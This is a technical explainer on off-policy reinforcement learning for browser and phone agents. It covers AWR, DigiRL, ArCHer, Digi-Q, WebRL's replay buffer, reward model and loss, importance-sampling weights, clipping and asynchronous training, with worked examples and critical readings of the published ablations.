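In the best-sellers example, the click on "REPORTS" has an advantage of $0.40 - 0.25 = +0.15$, and the alternatives have −0.15. With $\beta = 1$, the target probability of the click is 57%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 95%. These figures assume exact advantages. If the software uses the raw outcome of each episode in place of $Q$, a success gets $e^{1/\beta}$ times the weight of a failure from the same history. As $\beta$ shrinks, the relative weight of failures approaches zero and the target approaches 80%, the result of filtered cloning. A small $\beta$ can also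 produce very large weights, so Peng and colleagues cap them. With $\beta = 0.05$, a success gets a weight of about 3.3 million if the critic had estimated a 25% chance of success.

### Why old data is acceptable, and what it costs

Unlike the policy gradient, AWR's loss is an average over the stored actions, so it needs no importance ratio to correct for an older policy. The software also does not have to track which policy produced an action. If the store contains episodes from many versions of the policy, $\mu$ is their mixture, and Peng and colleagues fit one critic to the whole store to get the average baseline.

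AWR improves on the policies that produced the stored episodes, which may be worse than the current policy. Suppose the current policy already clicks "REPORTS" 90% of the time, but the stored episodes come from the older policy that did so half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the target is still 57%, so training makes the current policy worse. A smaller $\beta$ or a store limited to recent episodes reduces this effect.

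Old data also biases the advantages, because they depend on what the older policy did next. If that policy usually mistyped the dates after opening the reports menu, the click that opened the menu looks worse than it would be for the current policy. AWR also only reweights stored actions, so it can't directly teach the agent an action that no earlier policy tried.

### DigiRL

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied a modified form of AWR to an agent that controls an Android phone. The agent sees the last two screenshots and can tap, swipe, type or press a button. Its tasks come from Android in the Wild, a large phone-task dataset. The General set contains questions such as "What's on the menu at Burger King?", and the Web Shopping set contains tasks such as searching for a keyboard on walmart.com and selecting the first result. The agent is limited to 10 steps on General tasks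 and 20 on Web Shopping tasks.

The model, AutoUI, has about 1.3 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations. After every step, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judges whether the screen shows that the task is complete. Bai and colleagues report an average error of 2.8% compared with human judgement, but this figure seems to compare overall success rates, in which false positives and false negatives can cancel out.

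DigiRL has an offline training stage, which uses only existing episodes, and an online stage, which adds new ones. For the offline stage, the original AutoUI model attempts the training tasks about 500 times. DigiRL fits its critics to these episodes and trains the policy on the successes. In each round of the online stage, the current policy attempts 16 tasks, and DigiRL adds the episodes to a replay buffer, then updates the critics 5 times and the policy 20 times. The buffer holds both successes and failures and has a capacity of 5,000. If that number counts episodes, the buffer never filled, because a whole run used only about 1,500.

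DigiRL has two critics, and both learn to predict whether an episode will succeed. The *instruction-level* critic sees only the task, so its prediction $V^{\text{instruct}}$ is a measure of how easy the task is for the agent. The *step-level* critic also sees the current screen. In the online stage, they select the training data in two steps:

1. DigiRL ranks the episodes by $r - V^{\text{instruct}}$ and keeps the top ones. A success on a task with a predicted success rate of 20% scores 0.8, while one on a task with a predicted rate of 90% scores only 0.1. This stops easy tasks from dominating. Failures always score zero or less, so they rank below the successes.

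2. Within those episodes, it scores each action and keeps only those that seem to have helped. For an action $k$ steps before the end of a successful episode, the score is

$$\lambda^k + (1-\lambda^k)\,\big[V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\big]$$

The last action has $k = 0$, so its score is 1. The policy then imitates the actions whose score is above $1/H$, where $H$ is the step limit. Bai and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.5$, so with a limit of 10 steps, an action up to three steps before the end passes even if the critic's estimate doesn't change. An action four steps before the end must raise the estimated chance of success by at least 4 percentage points. Because earlier actions pass only if the critic's estimate rises enough, the filter can remove detours that filtered cloning would imitate.

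All actions that pass the filter get the same weight. This hard filter replaces AWR's exponential weights, so there is no $\beta$ to choose. It worked about as well as the best exponential version Bai and colleagues found.

| Method | Episodes | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoUI before reinforcement learning | None | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Filtered cloning | About 1,500 from the original model | 50.7% | 45.8% |
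| DigiRL | About 1,500 from the original model | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered cloning | About 500 from the original model, then 1,000 new | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL | About 500 from the original model, then 1,000 new | 71.9% | 67.2% |

Each score covers 96 test tasks and is an average of three runs for the offline versions and two for the online ones. DigiRL completed about 10 more tasks than online filtered cloning on General and about 9 more on Web Shopping.

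Fresh episodes mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. With the total number of episodes held roughly constant, replacing two-thirds of the original model's episodes with new ones raised filtered cloning by 11 to 12 points and DigiRL by 9 to 21. This comparison doesn't separate two possible causes, because the new episodes came from a better policy and showed the current versions of the websites, some of which had changed since the offline collection. In a separate test, a trained policy that received no more updates gradually got worse within days as sites and apps changed, while one that kept training on new episodes did not.

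On Web Shopping, the step-level filter improved efficiency by about 12%, and training the critics with a classification loss instead of a squared-error loss improved performance by about the same amount. Choosing episodes with the instruction-level critic made learning about 25% faster than filtered cloning. DigiRL's successful episodes on General were also shorter, averaging 4.4 to 5.0 steps, compared with 6.1 to 6.6 for filtered cloning.

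DigiRL is now mainly of historical interest because its model is small, its tasks are short, and later systems perform better. Digi-Q, the next system from the same researchers, beat it on the same phone tasks without new episodes, and OpenWebRL and WebGym train much stronger models on more varied websites. DigiRL is now used mostly as a baseline. For example, *Beyond Syntax* (2025) runs both DigiRL and filtered cloning on WebArena-Lite, starting from a Llama-3.1-8B model that the developers of WebRL had already trained by behavior cloning.

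### Learning from every stored turn: ArCHer

DigiRL's policy still imitates stored actions. A critic that can evaluate any action, including an untried one, allows a different use of old episodes. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains such a critic on every stored turn. The current policy then writes a new response to a stored history, the critic estimates how good that response is, and the policy learns from the estimate by the ordinary policy gradient. Because the response comes from the current policy, the method again needs no importance ratio on the actions. The software also doesn't have to carry out the response in a browser, since the critic evaluates it.

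The critic learns $Q(h,a)$ by *temporal-difference learning*, which uses its own estimate for the next turn as the training target:

$$Q(h_t,a_t)\ \leftarrow\ r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h)\ \leftarrow\ \text{average of } Q(h,a) \text{ over new actions from } \pi_\theta$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, which for a binary outcome is 0 until the last turn. The formula makes failed episodes useful. If an agent opens the reports menu and later mistypes the end date, the click on "REPORTS" still gets the estimated value of the reports menu. The critic has learned that value from all the episodes that went through the menu, including the successes. Because $V$ uses the current policy's actions, the estimate can also rise as the agent learns to enter dates correctly.

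On Twenty Questions, a word-guessing game, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. The claim that ArCHer is about 100 times more sample-efficient than on-policy training comes from this result. The comparison used a small model, GPT-2, and a low target score, equivalent to using almost all twenty questions, so the factor may be quite different for a modern web agent. ArCHer also beat filtered cloning on WebShop.

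In another guessing game, training was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 episodes, probably because the critic overfitted to them. Larger buffers fixed this, but increasing the size beyond a certain point made no further difference.

### Learning without new episodes: Digi-Q

ArCHer normally keeps collecting episodes, which expose the critic's errors. With a fixed store, nothing corrects a critic that overestimates untried actions, and the policy learns to choose them. When Zhou and colleagues trained ArCHer this way on Twenty Questions, the policy gradient scored −20, the worst possible. Training the policy with AWR gave −14.1, better than filtered cloning's −15.4. AWR helps here because it tends to keep the policy close to the data.

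*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed store of episodes less cautiously. For each stored phone screen, a cloned policy proposes 16 actions. The critic ranks them, and the agent learns to imitate the best one if its estimated value is above the average for that screen. The agent can therefore learn actions that the stored episodes don't contain, but only ones that the cloned policy proposes.

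Digi-Q reached 71.2% on General from about 1,000 stored episodes and 58.0% on Web Shopping from about 1,300. Offline DigiRL reached 59.0% and 47.6%. DigiRL with new episodes reached 74.5% and 57.3%, so a better critic made up for most of the lack of new episodes.

Bai and colleagues also kept the critic fixed and changed only how the policy learned from it. They measured how far each policy moved from the one that collected the data.

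| Training of the policy on Web Shopping | Success rate | KL divergence from the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 0 |
| AWR | 19.4% | 2.84 |
| Policy gradient | 37.5% | 7.15 |
| Imitating the best of 16 actions | 58.0% | 3.28 |

Bai and colleagues attribute AWR's poor result to its conservatism, but that can't be the whole explanation. A policy that merely stayed close to the original would score about 25%, and the best-of-16 policy moved only slightly further from the original than AWR's did. Offline DigiRL, itself a variant of AWR, also scored far higher. Which actions the policy imitates seems to matter more here than how far it moves from the original.

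### Why critics are hard to train

A critic for a web or phone agent has little to learn from, because a ten-turn episode contains only one informative number. If only 5% of episodes succeed, a critic that always predicts failure is right 95% of the time. Training the critic directly on final outcomes is noisy, because the same good action can precede either success or failure. When Bai and colleagues trained Digi-Q's critic this way, the agent's success rate on Web Shopping fell from 58.0% to 37.5%.

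Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise but trains the critic on its own estimates, so an error about one page spreads to the pages before it. The problem is worse when the critic estimates a value for every token, because the success signal must then pass back through hundreds of steps instead of ten. Zhou and colleagues couldn't get one such token-level method to work, and another took more than ten days on a task that filtered cloning finished in less than a day.

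A critic can also learn to ignore the action. The current screen alone often predicts the outcome fairly well, and the coordinates of a tap on the right button differ by only a few digits from those of a tap just beside it. To counter this, Digi-Q first trains a vision-language model to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen. It then freezes that model and trains only a small network on top, with about 1% of the parameters, which also keeps learning stable. Without the first step, the agent reached 31.9%, barely better than the policy that collected the data.

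Digi-Q's critic had to be accurate only near the policy that collected the stored data. Bai and colleagues expect that using Digi-Q for online training would require a more robust critic, because the agent would soon reach screens and choose actions unlike any in that data.

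## WebRL: a buffer of successes, a trained judge and generated tasks

WebRL trains on stored episodes but keeps adding new ones from new tasks. Qi and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, designed it to cope with a shortage of both training tasks and successes. WebArena-Lite's demonstrations cover only about a thousand tasks, so GPT-4o writes more as training proceeds. The new tasks have no checking program, so WebRL needs a judge to decide whether the agent succeeded. Its replay buffer is mainly there to keep the agent from forgetting old tasks as new ones are introduced.

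### One phase of training

Training starts with behaviour cloning on the demonstrations. The cloned model then attempts the same tasks, and the software lists the ones it fails. The demonstrations themselves become the first contents of the buffer. Eight phases follow, with the same steps in each:

1. GPT-4o receives some of the failed tasks and writes new ones for the same website. The prompt asks for similar difficulty and more variety. It also tells GPT-4o to reuse the names of products, places and users from the examples, since an invented product wouldn't exist on the site.

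2. The critic estimates the agent's chance of success from the first page of each new task, and the software keeps tasks with an estimate between 5% and 75%. Qi and colleagues also remove tasks that the sites can't support, such as checking traffic on the map or handling a refund in the shop administration site.

3. The agent attempts 500 of the remaining tasks.

4. A trained reward model labels each episode as a success or a failure.

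5. The software adds stored actions from the buffer, up to twice the amount of new data, and trains the policy and the critic on the mixture for one pass.

6. The new successes join the buffer, and the new failures join the list that GPT-4o draws on in the next phase.

Some generated tasks are clearer versions of old ones. For example, a task from the second phase specifies a yearly interval for the results, which an earlier task had left vague. The agent completed the clearer version, and Qi and colleagues argue that such a success helps it with the original. Other generated tasks are harder than the ones they were based on. The agent fails these and later gets further variations of them.

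The critic's filter serves the same purpose as OpenWebRL's dynamic sampling, but it rejects a task before the agent attempts it. The filter depends on the critic's accuracy, however. In the first phase, the critic is a copy of the cloned model with a randomly initialised output layer, so its estimates can't be informative until it has had some training.

### The reward model

WebRL's judge is a Llama-3.1-8B model that takes as input the task, the agent's past actions and the HTML of the final page. The software then compares the probabilities the model gives to "YES" and "NO". To train the judge, Qi and colleagues reworded WebArena-Lite's training tasks, changed details such as place and product names, and adjusted the checking rules to match. They ran several agents on these tasks and used the rules to label the results. The labelled results and the original demonstrations made up 12,200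 training examples.

The reward model agreed with WebArena-Lite's rules on 80.8% of test episodes, while GPT-4 with the same input agreed on 71.9%. On a sample of about 100 human-labelled episodes, the figures were 79.4% and 71.2%. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the episodes succeeded. If 20% did, a judge that always answered "NO" would also be right 80% of the time.

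Wang and colleagues used the same judge to train MiRA, and say that it often accepts an episode that ends on the right page without checking the details of the answer. After training, their agent got stuck less often but stopped with a wrong answer more often, which they attribute partly to the judge. In the best-sellers task, an agent that ran the correct report but named the wrong three products might therefore pass, and its episode would go into the buffer.

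### The policy loss

At the start of each phase, the software keeps a frozen copy of the current policy as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The aim for the phase is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is the same kind of problem that leads to AWR, and the best policy $\pi^*$ has the same exponential form, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the policy that produced the data. Taking logarithms gives

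$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} = r_t + V^*(h_{t+1}) - V^*(h_t) = A^*(h_t,a_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, and $V^*(h)$ is the highest expected reward the agent can get from that point after subtracting the KL penalty. The normalising term $Z(h)$ from AWR's formula doesn't appear because this definition of $V^*$ already includes it.

WebRL trains the policy to satisfy this equation as closely as possible, using an estimated advantage $A$:

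$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)} - A(h,a)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the mixture of new and stored data. Each action contributes zero loss when its probability is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{A/\beta}$. That target doesn't depend on which policy chose the action or how often, so the software can train on stored actions without an importance ratio. The advantage estimate can still be out of date, because it depends partly on what an older policy did next.

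AWR also needs no importance ratio, but it can pull the policy back towards an older, worse one. WebRL measures change from the policy at the start of the phase, so a positive advantage sets an action's target probability above the probability that policy gave it. WebRL can also directly lower the probability of a bad action, whereas AWR's weights are always positive, so it can only give failed actions a smaller weight.

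The reference policy limits how far the policy moves in each phase, but not over the whole run. With $\beta = 1$, an advantage of +0.1 sets a target about 1.1 times the reference probability. If the same action had the same advantage in all eight phases, its probability could rise to about 2.2 times its starting value. Wang and colleagues, whose MiRA uses the same form of loss, point out that staying near a reference policy doesn't guarantee that each phase improves on the previous one.

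### The critic and the advantage

The critic $V(h_t)$ learns to predict whether the episode will succeed. With $r$ as the final reward, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(V) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[r\log V(h_t) + (1-r)\log\big(1-V(h_t)\big)\right]$$

Every turn in a successful episode has the label 1, and every turn in a failed one has the label 0. The advantage blends the change in the critic's estimate with the final outcome:

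$$A(h_t,a_t) = \lambda\big[r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\big] + (1-\lambda)\big[r - V(h_t)\big]$$

Qi and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.5$, so the two parts have equal weight. The last action has no next page, so both parts equal $r - V(h_T)$.

Suppose the agent clicks "REPORTS" in an episode that succeeds, and the critic's estimate rises from 25% to 50%. The advantage of the click is $0.5\times0.25 + 0.5\times0.75 = +0.50$. In another episode, the agent mistypes the end date and fails, and the estimate falls from 80% to 5%. The advantage of the typo is $0.5\times(-0.75) + 0.5\times(-0.80) = -0.775$. The table shows the resulting targets with $\beta = 1$, assuming the reference policy gives the click a probability of 50% and the typo 20%.

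| Action | Advantage | Probability under the reference policy | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on "REPORTS" in a success | +0.50 | 50% | 82% |
| Mistyped date in a failure | −0.775 | 20% | 9% |

Apart from a constant factor, the update is the behaviour cloning update for each action, multiplied by

$$A(h,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}$$

For the click, this multiplier starts at +0.50 and shrinks to +0.16 once the probability reaches 70%. For the typo, it starts at −0.775. If updates on other data push the typo's probability below its target, to 5%, the multiplier becomes +0.61 and raises the probability again. This prevents unlimited negative updates.

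The same click on "REPORTS" in an episode that later fails has an advantage of $0.5\times0.25 + 0.5\times(-0.25) = 0$. The critic's positive estimate of the click cancels the bad outcome, so the update neither encourages nor discourages the click. Under GRPO, the click received −0.58, the same as the typo.

The value of $\beta$ matters. The critic predicts the plain chance of success instead of $V^*$, so the targets may not be valid probabilities. With $\beta$ below about 0.72, the target for the click is above 100%, and the update keeps pushing the probability towards 1. This may be why a $\beta$ of 0.01 hurt performance when Qi and colleagues varied it in a single phase. Without the buffer, performance rose with $\beta$ at first but fell at values of 1 or more, where the policy could barely change. With the buffer, performance stayed high at large values too.

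### Which stored actions return to training

The buffer keeps only successes. In each phase, the software measures how surprising the current policy finds each stored action, using its *perplexity*:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{k=1}^{|a|}\log p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $|a|$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the policy was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one half. WebRL uses stored actions with a perplexity between 1/0.95 and 1/0.5, or about 1.05 to 2, so the typical token has a probability between 50% and 95%.

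The policy learns little from actions it is already very likely to take. An update on a token changes the model's score for it roughly in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so a token at 98% has almost no effect. These actions would also take up much of the limited space for stored data, and Qi and colleagues think that repeating them causes overfitting. Very surprising actions produce updates close to the largest possible, and changing the weights enough to make these actions likely can disturb the policy's behaviour elsewhere. By leaving them out, the filter keeps the stored data close to what the policy already does, which limits the drift that old episodes can cause.

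Because perplexity is an average over tokens, it can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose a response has 30 tokens, and the policy gives 29 of them a probability of 99% but the number of the correct link only 1%. The perplexity is 1.18, inside the range, so the filter keeps the action. This is a good action to keep, since the policy gets the format right but almost never picks the right link. But if the policy has lost a skill so thoroughly that the old actions have very high perplexity, the filter works against the purpose of the buffer by removing the examples that could restore the skill.

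Qi and colleagues compared four ranges in the first phase.

| Perplexity of the stored actions | Success rate | Tasks out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.05 | 27.9% | 46 |
| 1.05 to 2 | 31.5% | 52 |
| Above 2 | 23.0% | 38 |
| No limits | 29.1% | 48 |

The gap between the chosen range and very surprising actions is fairly large, but the filter beat no filter by only four tasks, which could be chance. The test also covers just one phase, when the buffer contained the original demonstrations, so it tests which demonstrations are worth repeating and doesn't directly test the filter on the agent's own old episodes.

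Storing failures as well made progress slower and less steady. Qi and colleagues explain that correct actions in failed episodes tend to get negative advantages. New failures have this problem too, but it is worse for old ones, which may reflect mistakes the agent no longer makes.

Keeping only successes has drawbacks. A wrong click that lowers the critic's estimate from 50% to 30% still gets an advantage of +0.15 if the agent recovers and succeeds, so the update makes the mistake more likely. The buffer may also make the critic too optimistic, because the critic trains on the same mix of stored successes and new episodes. If the agent succeeds on 40% of new tasks and there is twice as much stored data as new data, about 80% of the critic's training data come from successes. A critic that can't distinguish old tasks from new ones would then overestimate the agent's chances, which would shrink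 the advantages of new successes and make those of new failures more negative.

### Results

Qi and colleagues trained two small models and one large one and tested them on WebArena-Lite.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 4.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| Filtered cloning | 23.0% | 24.8% | Not tested |
| AWR | 28.5% | 27.9% | Not tested |
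| DigiRL | 30.3% | 31.5% | Not tested |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 47.3% for the 70B model, but the paper's table gives 49.1%, a difference of three tasks. With either figure, the large model was barely better than the small ones after cloning but clearly better after WebRL.

The 8B model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 46.7% on GitLab and from 20.0% to 54.3% on shop administration, but only from 33.3% to 36.7% on the map. WebAgent-R1's 3B model also gained most on the first two sites and nothing on the map. Much of WebRL's improvement came from getting stuck less often. The cloned model tended to keep scrolling down tables, while the WebRL agent learned to change its approach. When a search for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" found nothing useful, it searched for "Pharmacy near CMU" instead.

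The table overstates the advantage of WebRL's algorithm. Filtered cloning and AWR used only the episodes from WebRL's first phase, so they had about an eighth as many new episodes as WebRL. DigiRL had eight rounds of interaction, but only on the tasks from the first phase. When Qi and colleagues gave DigiRL newly generated tasks, it improved considerably but still scored below WebRL.

The main result seems reasonably stable. Four runs with different random seeds all improved overall and finished above every baseline. Three prompts for generating tasks led to success rates of 42.4%, 40.6% and 43.6%.

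Other researchers have measured lower success rates. Wang and colleagues downloaded the trained 8B model and measured 38.8% in their own setup, with a standard error of 1.1 points. They also trained Gemma 3 with WebRL for six phases, and its success rate rose only from 30.9% after cloning to 35.1%. The shorter training and the better starting point may each explain part of the small gain. On all 812 WebArena tasks, the Gemma model's rate rose from 18.8% to 24.0%. *DynaWeb* (2026) reports an average of 26.7% on WebArena's self-hosted sites for a Llama-3.1-8B agent trained with WebRL. Lower scores on the full benchmark are expected, since WebArena-Lite leaves out the tasks that span several sites and repairs some faulty ones.

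### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts matter, Qi and colleagues retrained the 8B model without some of them.

| Version | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Full WebRL | 42.4% |
| Without generated tasks | 33% to 35% |
| Imitating successes instead of the KL-constrained loss | 33% to 35% |
| Without the buffer | 24.8% |
| Without the buffer, imitating successes | 20.0% |
| Cloned model before reinforcement learning | 20.6% |

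Without generated tasks, WebRL finished only slightly above DigiRL, so the new tasks account for much of its lead. But their benefit may run out. Wang and colleagues choose tasks for MiRA mostly from a fixed pool of 1,573 generated ones, and the share of selected tasks that were unlike any from earlier phases fell from 74% in the first phase to 8% in the sixth. WebRL generates new tasks in every phase, so it may keep its variety for longer, but GPT-4o still has only five sites and a limited set of names to work with.

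The test of the KL term removes more than the KL constraint. In that version, the policy simply imitates successes, so it also loses the critic's advantages and everything it could learn from failures. The drop of 7 to 10 points therefore measures the value of the whole loss. A test of the constraint alone would keep the advantages and remove only the reference policy.

The buffer made the largest difference. Without it, the agent solved 41 tasks instead of 70, and its performance got worse in later phases. The buffer also raised the final success rate from 20.0% to at least 33% when the policy only imitated successes, so its benefit doesn't depend on WebRL's particular loss. OpenWebRL also reports that repeatedly imitating fresh successes made a cloned agent worse, and WebRL's result suggests that mixing in older successes can prevent this.

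Still, this is weak evidence that replay is better than training on fresh episodes in general, because Qi and colleagues designed the rest of WebRL around the buffer. Each phase has new tasks based on recent failures, and the filter removes tasks that the critic scores as easy. Without the buffer, the agent therefore stops practising much of what it has mastered. WebAgent-R1 trains on the same 647 tasks throughout, so fresh episodes can maintain old skills.

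The version without the buffer also trains on as little as a third of the data in each phase, so it makes fewer updates. It loses the original demonstrations, which the full version can keep training on, and its critic learns from only a few hundred new episodes at a time. The best $\beta$ is probably different too, since the two versions responded differently to large values. Any of these differences could account for some of the 17.6-point gap. To isolate the effect of replay, a developer would need to replace the stored data with an equal amount of fresh data, include old tasks among the new ones, and tune $\beta$ separately for each version.

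## How old training data may be

OpenWebRL discards its episodes after two passes, while WebRL can train in its eighth phase on a successful episode from its first. Many systems fall between them, so on-policy training is a matter of degree. Because the policy changes with every update, an old episode contains choices the current agent might no longer make. It may also contain pages that no longer exist, since the website changes too.

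### Reweighting old episodes

The policy gradient is an average over episodes from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. If the episodes come from an older policy $\mu$, the software can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to episodes that have become more likely and less to those that have become less likely. Multiplying and dividing by $P_\mu(\tau)$, the episode's probability under the older policy, gives

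$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,r(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}\,r(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[w(\tau)\,r(\tau)\big]$$

where the weight is

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

The website's unknown response probabilities appear in both $P_\theta(\tau)$ and $P_\mu(\tau)$, so they cancel in the ratio $P_\theta(\tau)/P_\mu(\tau)$ if the site still behaves as it did when the data was collected. Weighting old episodes by this ratio also corrects the policy gradient.

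Suppose the older policy clicked "REPORTS" in 50% of its attempts at the best-sellers task and the current one does so in 90%. As before, 40% of the attempts with the click succeed and 10% of the others do. If nothing else has changed, a stored episode with the click gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and one without it gets 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The weighted success rate is $0.5\times1.8\times0.4 + 0.5\times0.2\times0.1$, or 37%. This equals the current policy's success rate, while the older policy's was 25%.

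Reweighting old episodes corrects for the change in policy only if the older policy had some chance of producing every episode that the current policy might produce. If the older policy never clicked "REPORTS", the replay buffer has no episodes with that click to reweight.

### How small changes multiply

The full weight of an episode is the product, over every token the agent wrote, of the token's new probability divided by its old one. If each token has become 1% more likely, an episode of 2,000 tokens gets a weight of $1.01^{2000}$, or about $4\times10^8$. If each has become 1% less likely, the weight is about $2\times10^{-9}$.

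Episodes of this length are common. Before any training, Wei and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B generated about 2,400 tokens per episode over 17 turns. Their Llama-3.1-8B generated about 430 over 11 turns, so the same 1% change per token would give its episodes a weight of about 70.

The correction is still right on average, but a few episodes can dominate a batch. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the *effective sample size*:

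$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight episodes with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one episode has a weight of 8 and the other seven have weights of 0.1 each, the effective sample size falls to about 1.2, and the update is almost as noisy as one from a single episode.

The example of $1.01^{2000}$ is extreme because every ratio is above 1. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so much of the change cancels. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective share of a large batch is roughly $e^{-n\sigma^2}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens per episode.

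| Typical change per token | Episodes of 400 tokens | Episodes of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 82% |
| 2% | 85% | 45% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.7% |

At 0.7%, OpenWebRL's batch of 240 episodes would be equivalent to fewer than two episodes. These figures are only a guide because real tokens aren't independent, but they show why an agent with long episodes can tolerate less change in its policy than one with short episodes.

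### Clipping and truncation

GRPO avoids the long product by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. This keeps the weights moderate but makes the correction incomplete. In the example above, the current policy reaches the reports menu in 90% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older policy. The ratio for a click inside the menu doesn't include that difference, so training gives the menu too little weight. The ratio also leaves out changes in the agent's later actions, so training still penalizes an early click for mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. The blog post *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* argues that token-level corrections become inconsistent when the data are old, and that whole-sequence weights make better use of additional compute.

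Clipping adds a further bias by removing the gradient from tokens whose probability ratios have passed its limits, which Yang and colleagues set at 0.8 and 1.28. These limits don't guarantee that the policy stays close to the old one. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the clip checks only the token the agent wrote and ignores changes in the probabilities of all the alternatives. It also criticises using one limit for all data. A tight limit slows learning from reliable tokens, while a loose one lets the policy change as much on the oldest tokens as on the rest.

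*Truncation* caps the weight at some value $c$ but keeps the episode in the update, so the weight becomes $\min(w, c)$. In the best-sellers example, a cap of 1.5 would reduce the weight of 1.8 and lower the estimated success rate from the correct 37% to 31%, but no episode could count for more than 1.5. Some systems cap each token's ratio instead, as the loss in Prime Intellect's training documentation does. Others drop data with extreme ratios. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's developers drop a response if its average ratio is above a threshold and its advantage is negative.

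All these methods add some bias to reduce noise. WebRL's loss doesn't require the ratio, but its perplexity filter also limits how far stored actions can be from what the current policy would do.

### Several passes over one batch

Updating the model more than once on the same batch is the mildest form of training on old data. Yang and colleagues compared one, two and three passes over each batch when training OpenWebRL's agent, and two worked best. With one pass, the agent improved more slowly and did worse on test tasks. With three, the training reward stayed high, but the success rate on test tasks peaked early and then fell.

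Two passes beat one without any extra browsing, so even a system designed for fresh episodes benefits from using them slightly late. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline with three passes to data that are too far off-policy and to over-optimisation, but the experiment can't separate the two, because by the third pass the policy has moved further from the one that produced the episodes and has also trained on the same 240 episodes three times. A high training reward with falling test results is typical of overfitting, which repetition alone could cause. A system that trains only once on each episode, but later, would use old data without repeating it.

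### Training while the browsers are running

Asynchronous training uses episodes from earlier versions of the model to avoid wasting time. Suppose each browser runs one episode, the average episode takes three minutes and the slowest takes ten. If the software waits for the whole batch, the browsers are idle 70% of the time, and the processors that update the model are idle until the last browser finishes.

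In an asynchronous system, the browsers and the updates run at the same time:

1. The browsers run episodes with the latest version of the model they have received.

2. Each finished episode joins a queue, along with the probability of every token the agent wrote and the version of the model that wrote it.

3. As soon as the queue contains enough episodes, the trainer takes a batch and updates the weights.

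4. The trainer sends the new weights to the model that controls the browsers, which meanwhile have carried on with other episodes.

The *lag* of an episode is the number of updates between the version that produced it and the version that trains on it.

Wei and colleagues also describe WebAgent-R1's browsing as asynchronous, meaning only that several browsers work on a task independently. The model doesn't change while they run, so the episodes are still fresh. Similarly, WebGym's collection system lets browsers run without waiting for each other, but this doesn't by itself make the episodes older.

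According to the conference summary of *Stable Asynchrony*, asynchronous training is now standard for most large-scale reinforcement learning of language models and is typically two to three times as fast as synchronous training. Web agents have even more to gain because they spend so much time loading pages, but slow episodes also make the training data older. If the model updates every two minutes, a ten-minute episode is five versions old when it finishes.

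*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this delay from the time an episode spends in the queue. The two need different remedies. A developer can shorten the queue by running fewer browsers or making updates faster, but faster updates increase the lag from a ten-minute episode. The paper's method, PACE, uses the number of waiting episodes to decide how many to reject, and a measure of their effective age to decide which ones. On mathematical problems, PACE gave better results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of its time savings.

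Many developers limit the lag. The blog post *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?* gives two examples from Chinese AI companies. MiniMax uses a first-in, first-out queue, so that no episode waits behind newer ones, and the system behind GLM-5 discards anything older than a set limit. For web agents, discarding episodes wastes the browsing that produced them. A strict limit also removes more of the hard tasks that need many steps, because the oldest episodes tend to be the longest. The agent could end up practising mostly short tasks even if the developer chose a balanced set.

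### AReaL and PipelineRL

AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, limits the lag and also changes the loss. GRPO's loss uses the old policy both as the denominator of the importance ratio and as the centre of the range within which the clip lets the policy move. The second use causes trouble when the data is old. Suppose a token had a probability of 50% when the agent wrote it, and later updates have raised it to 70%. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip's limits are 40% and 60%, so a success can't raise the probability further, but a failure can lower it to 40%.

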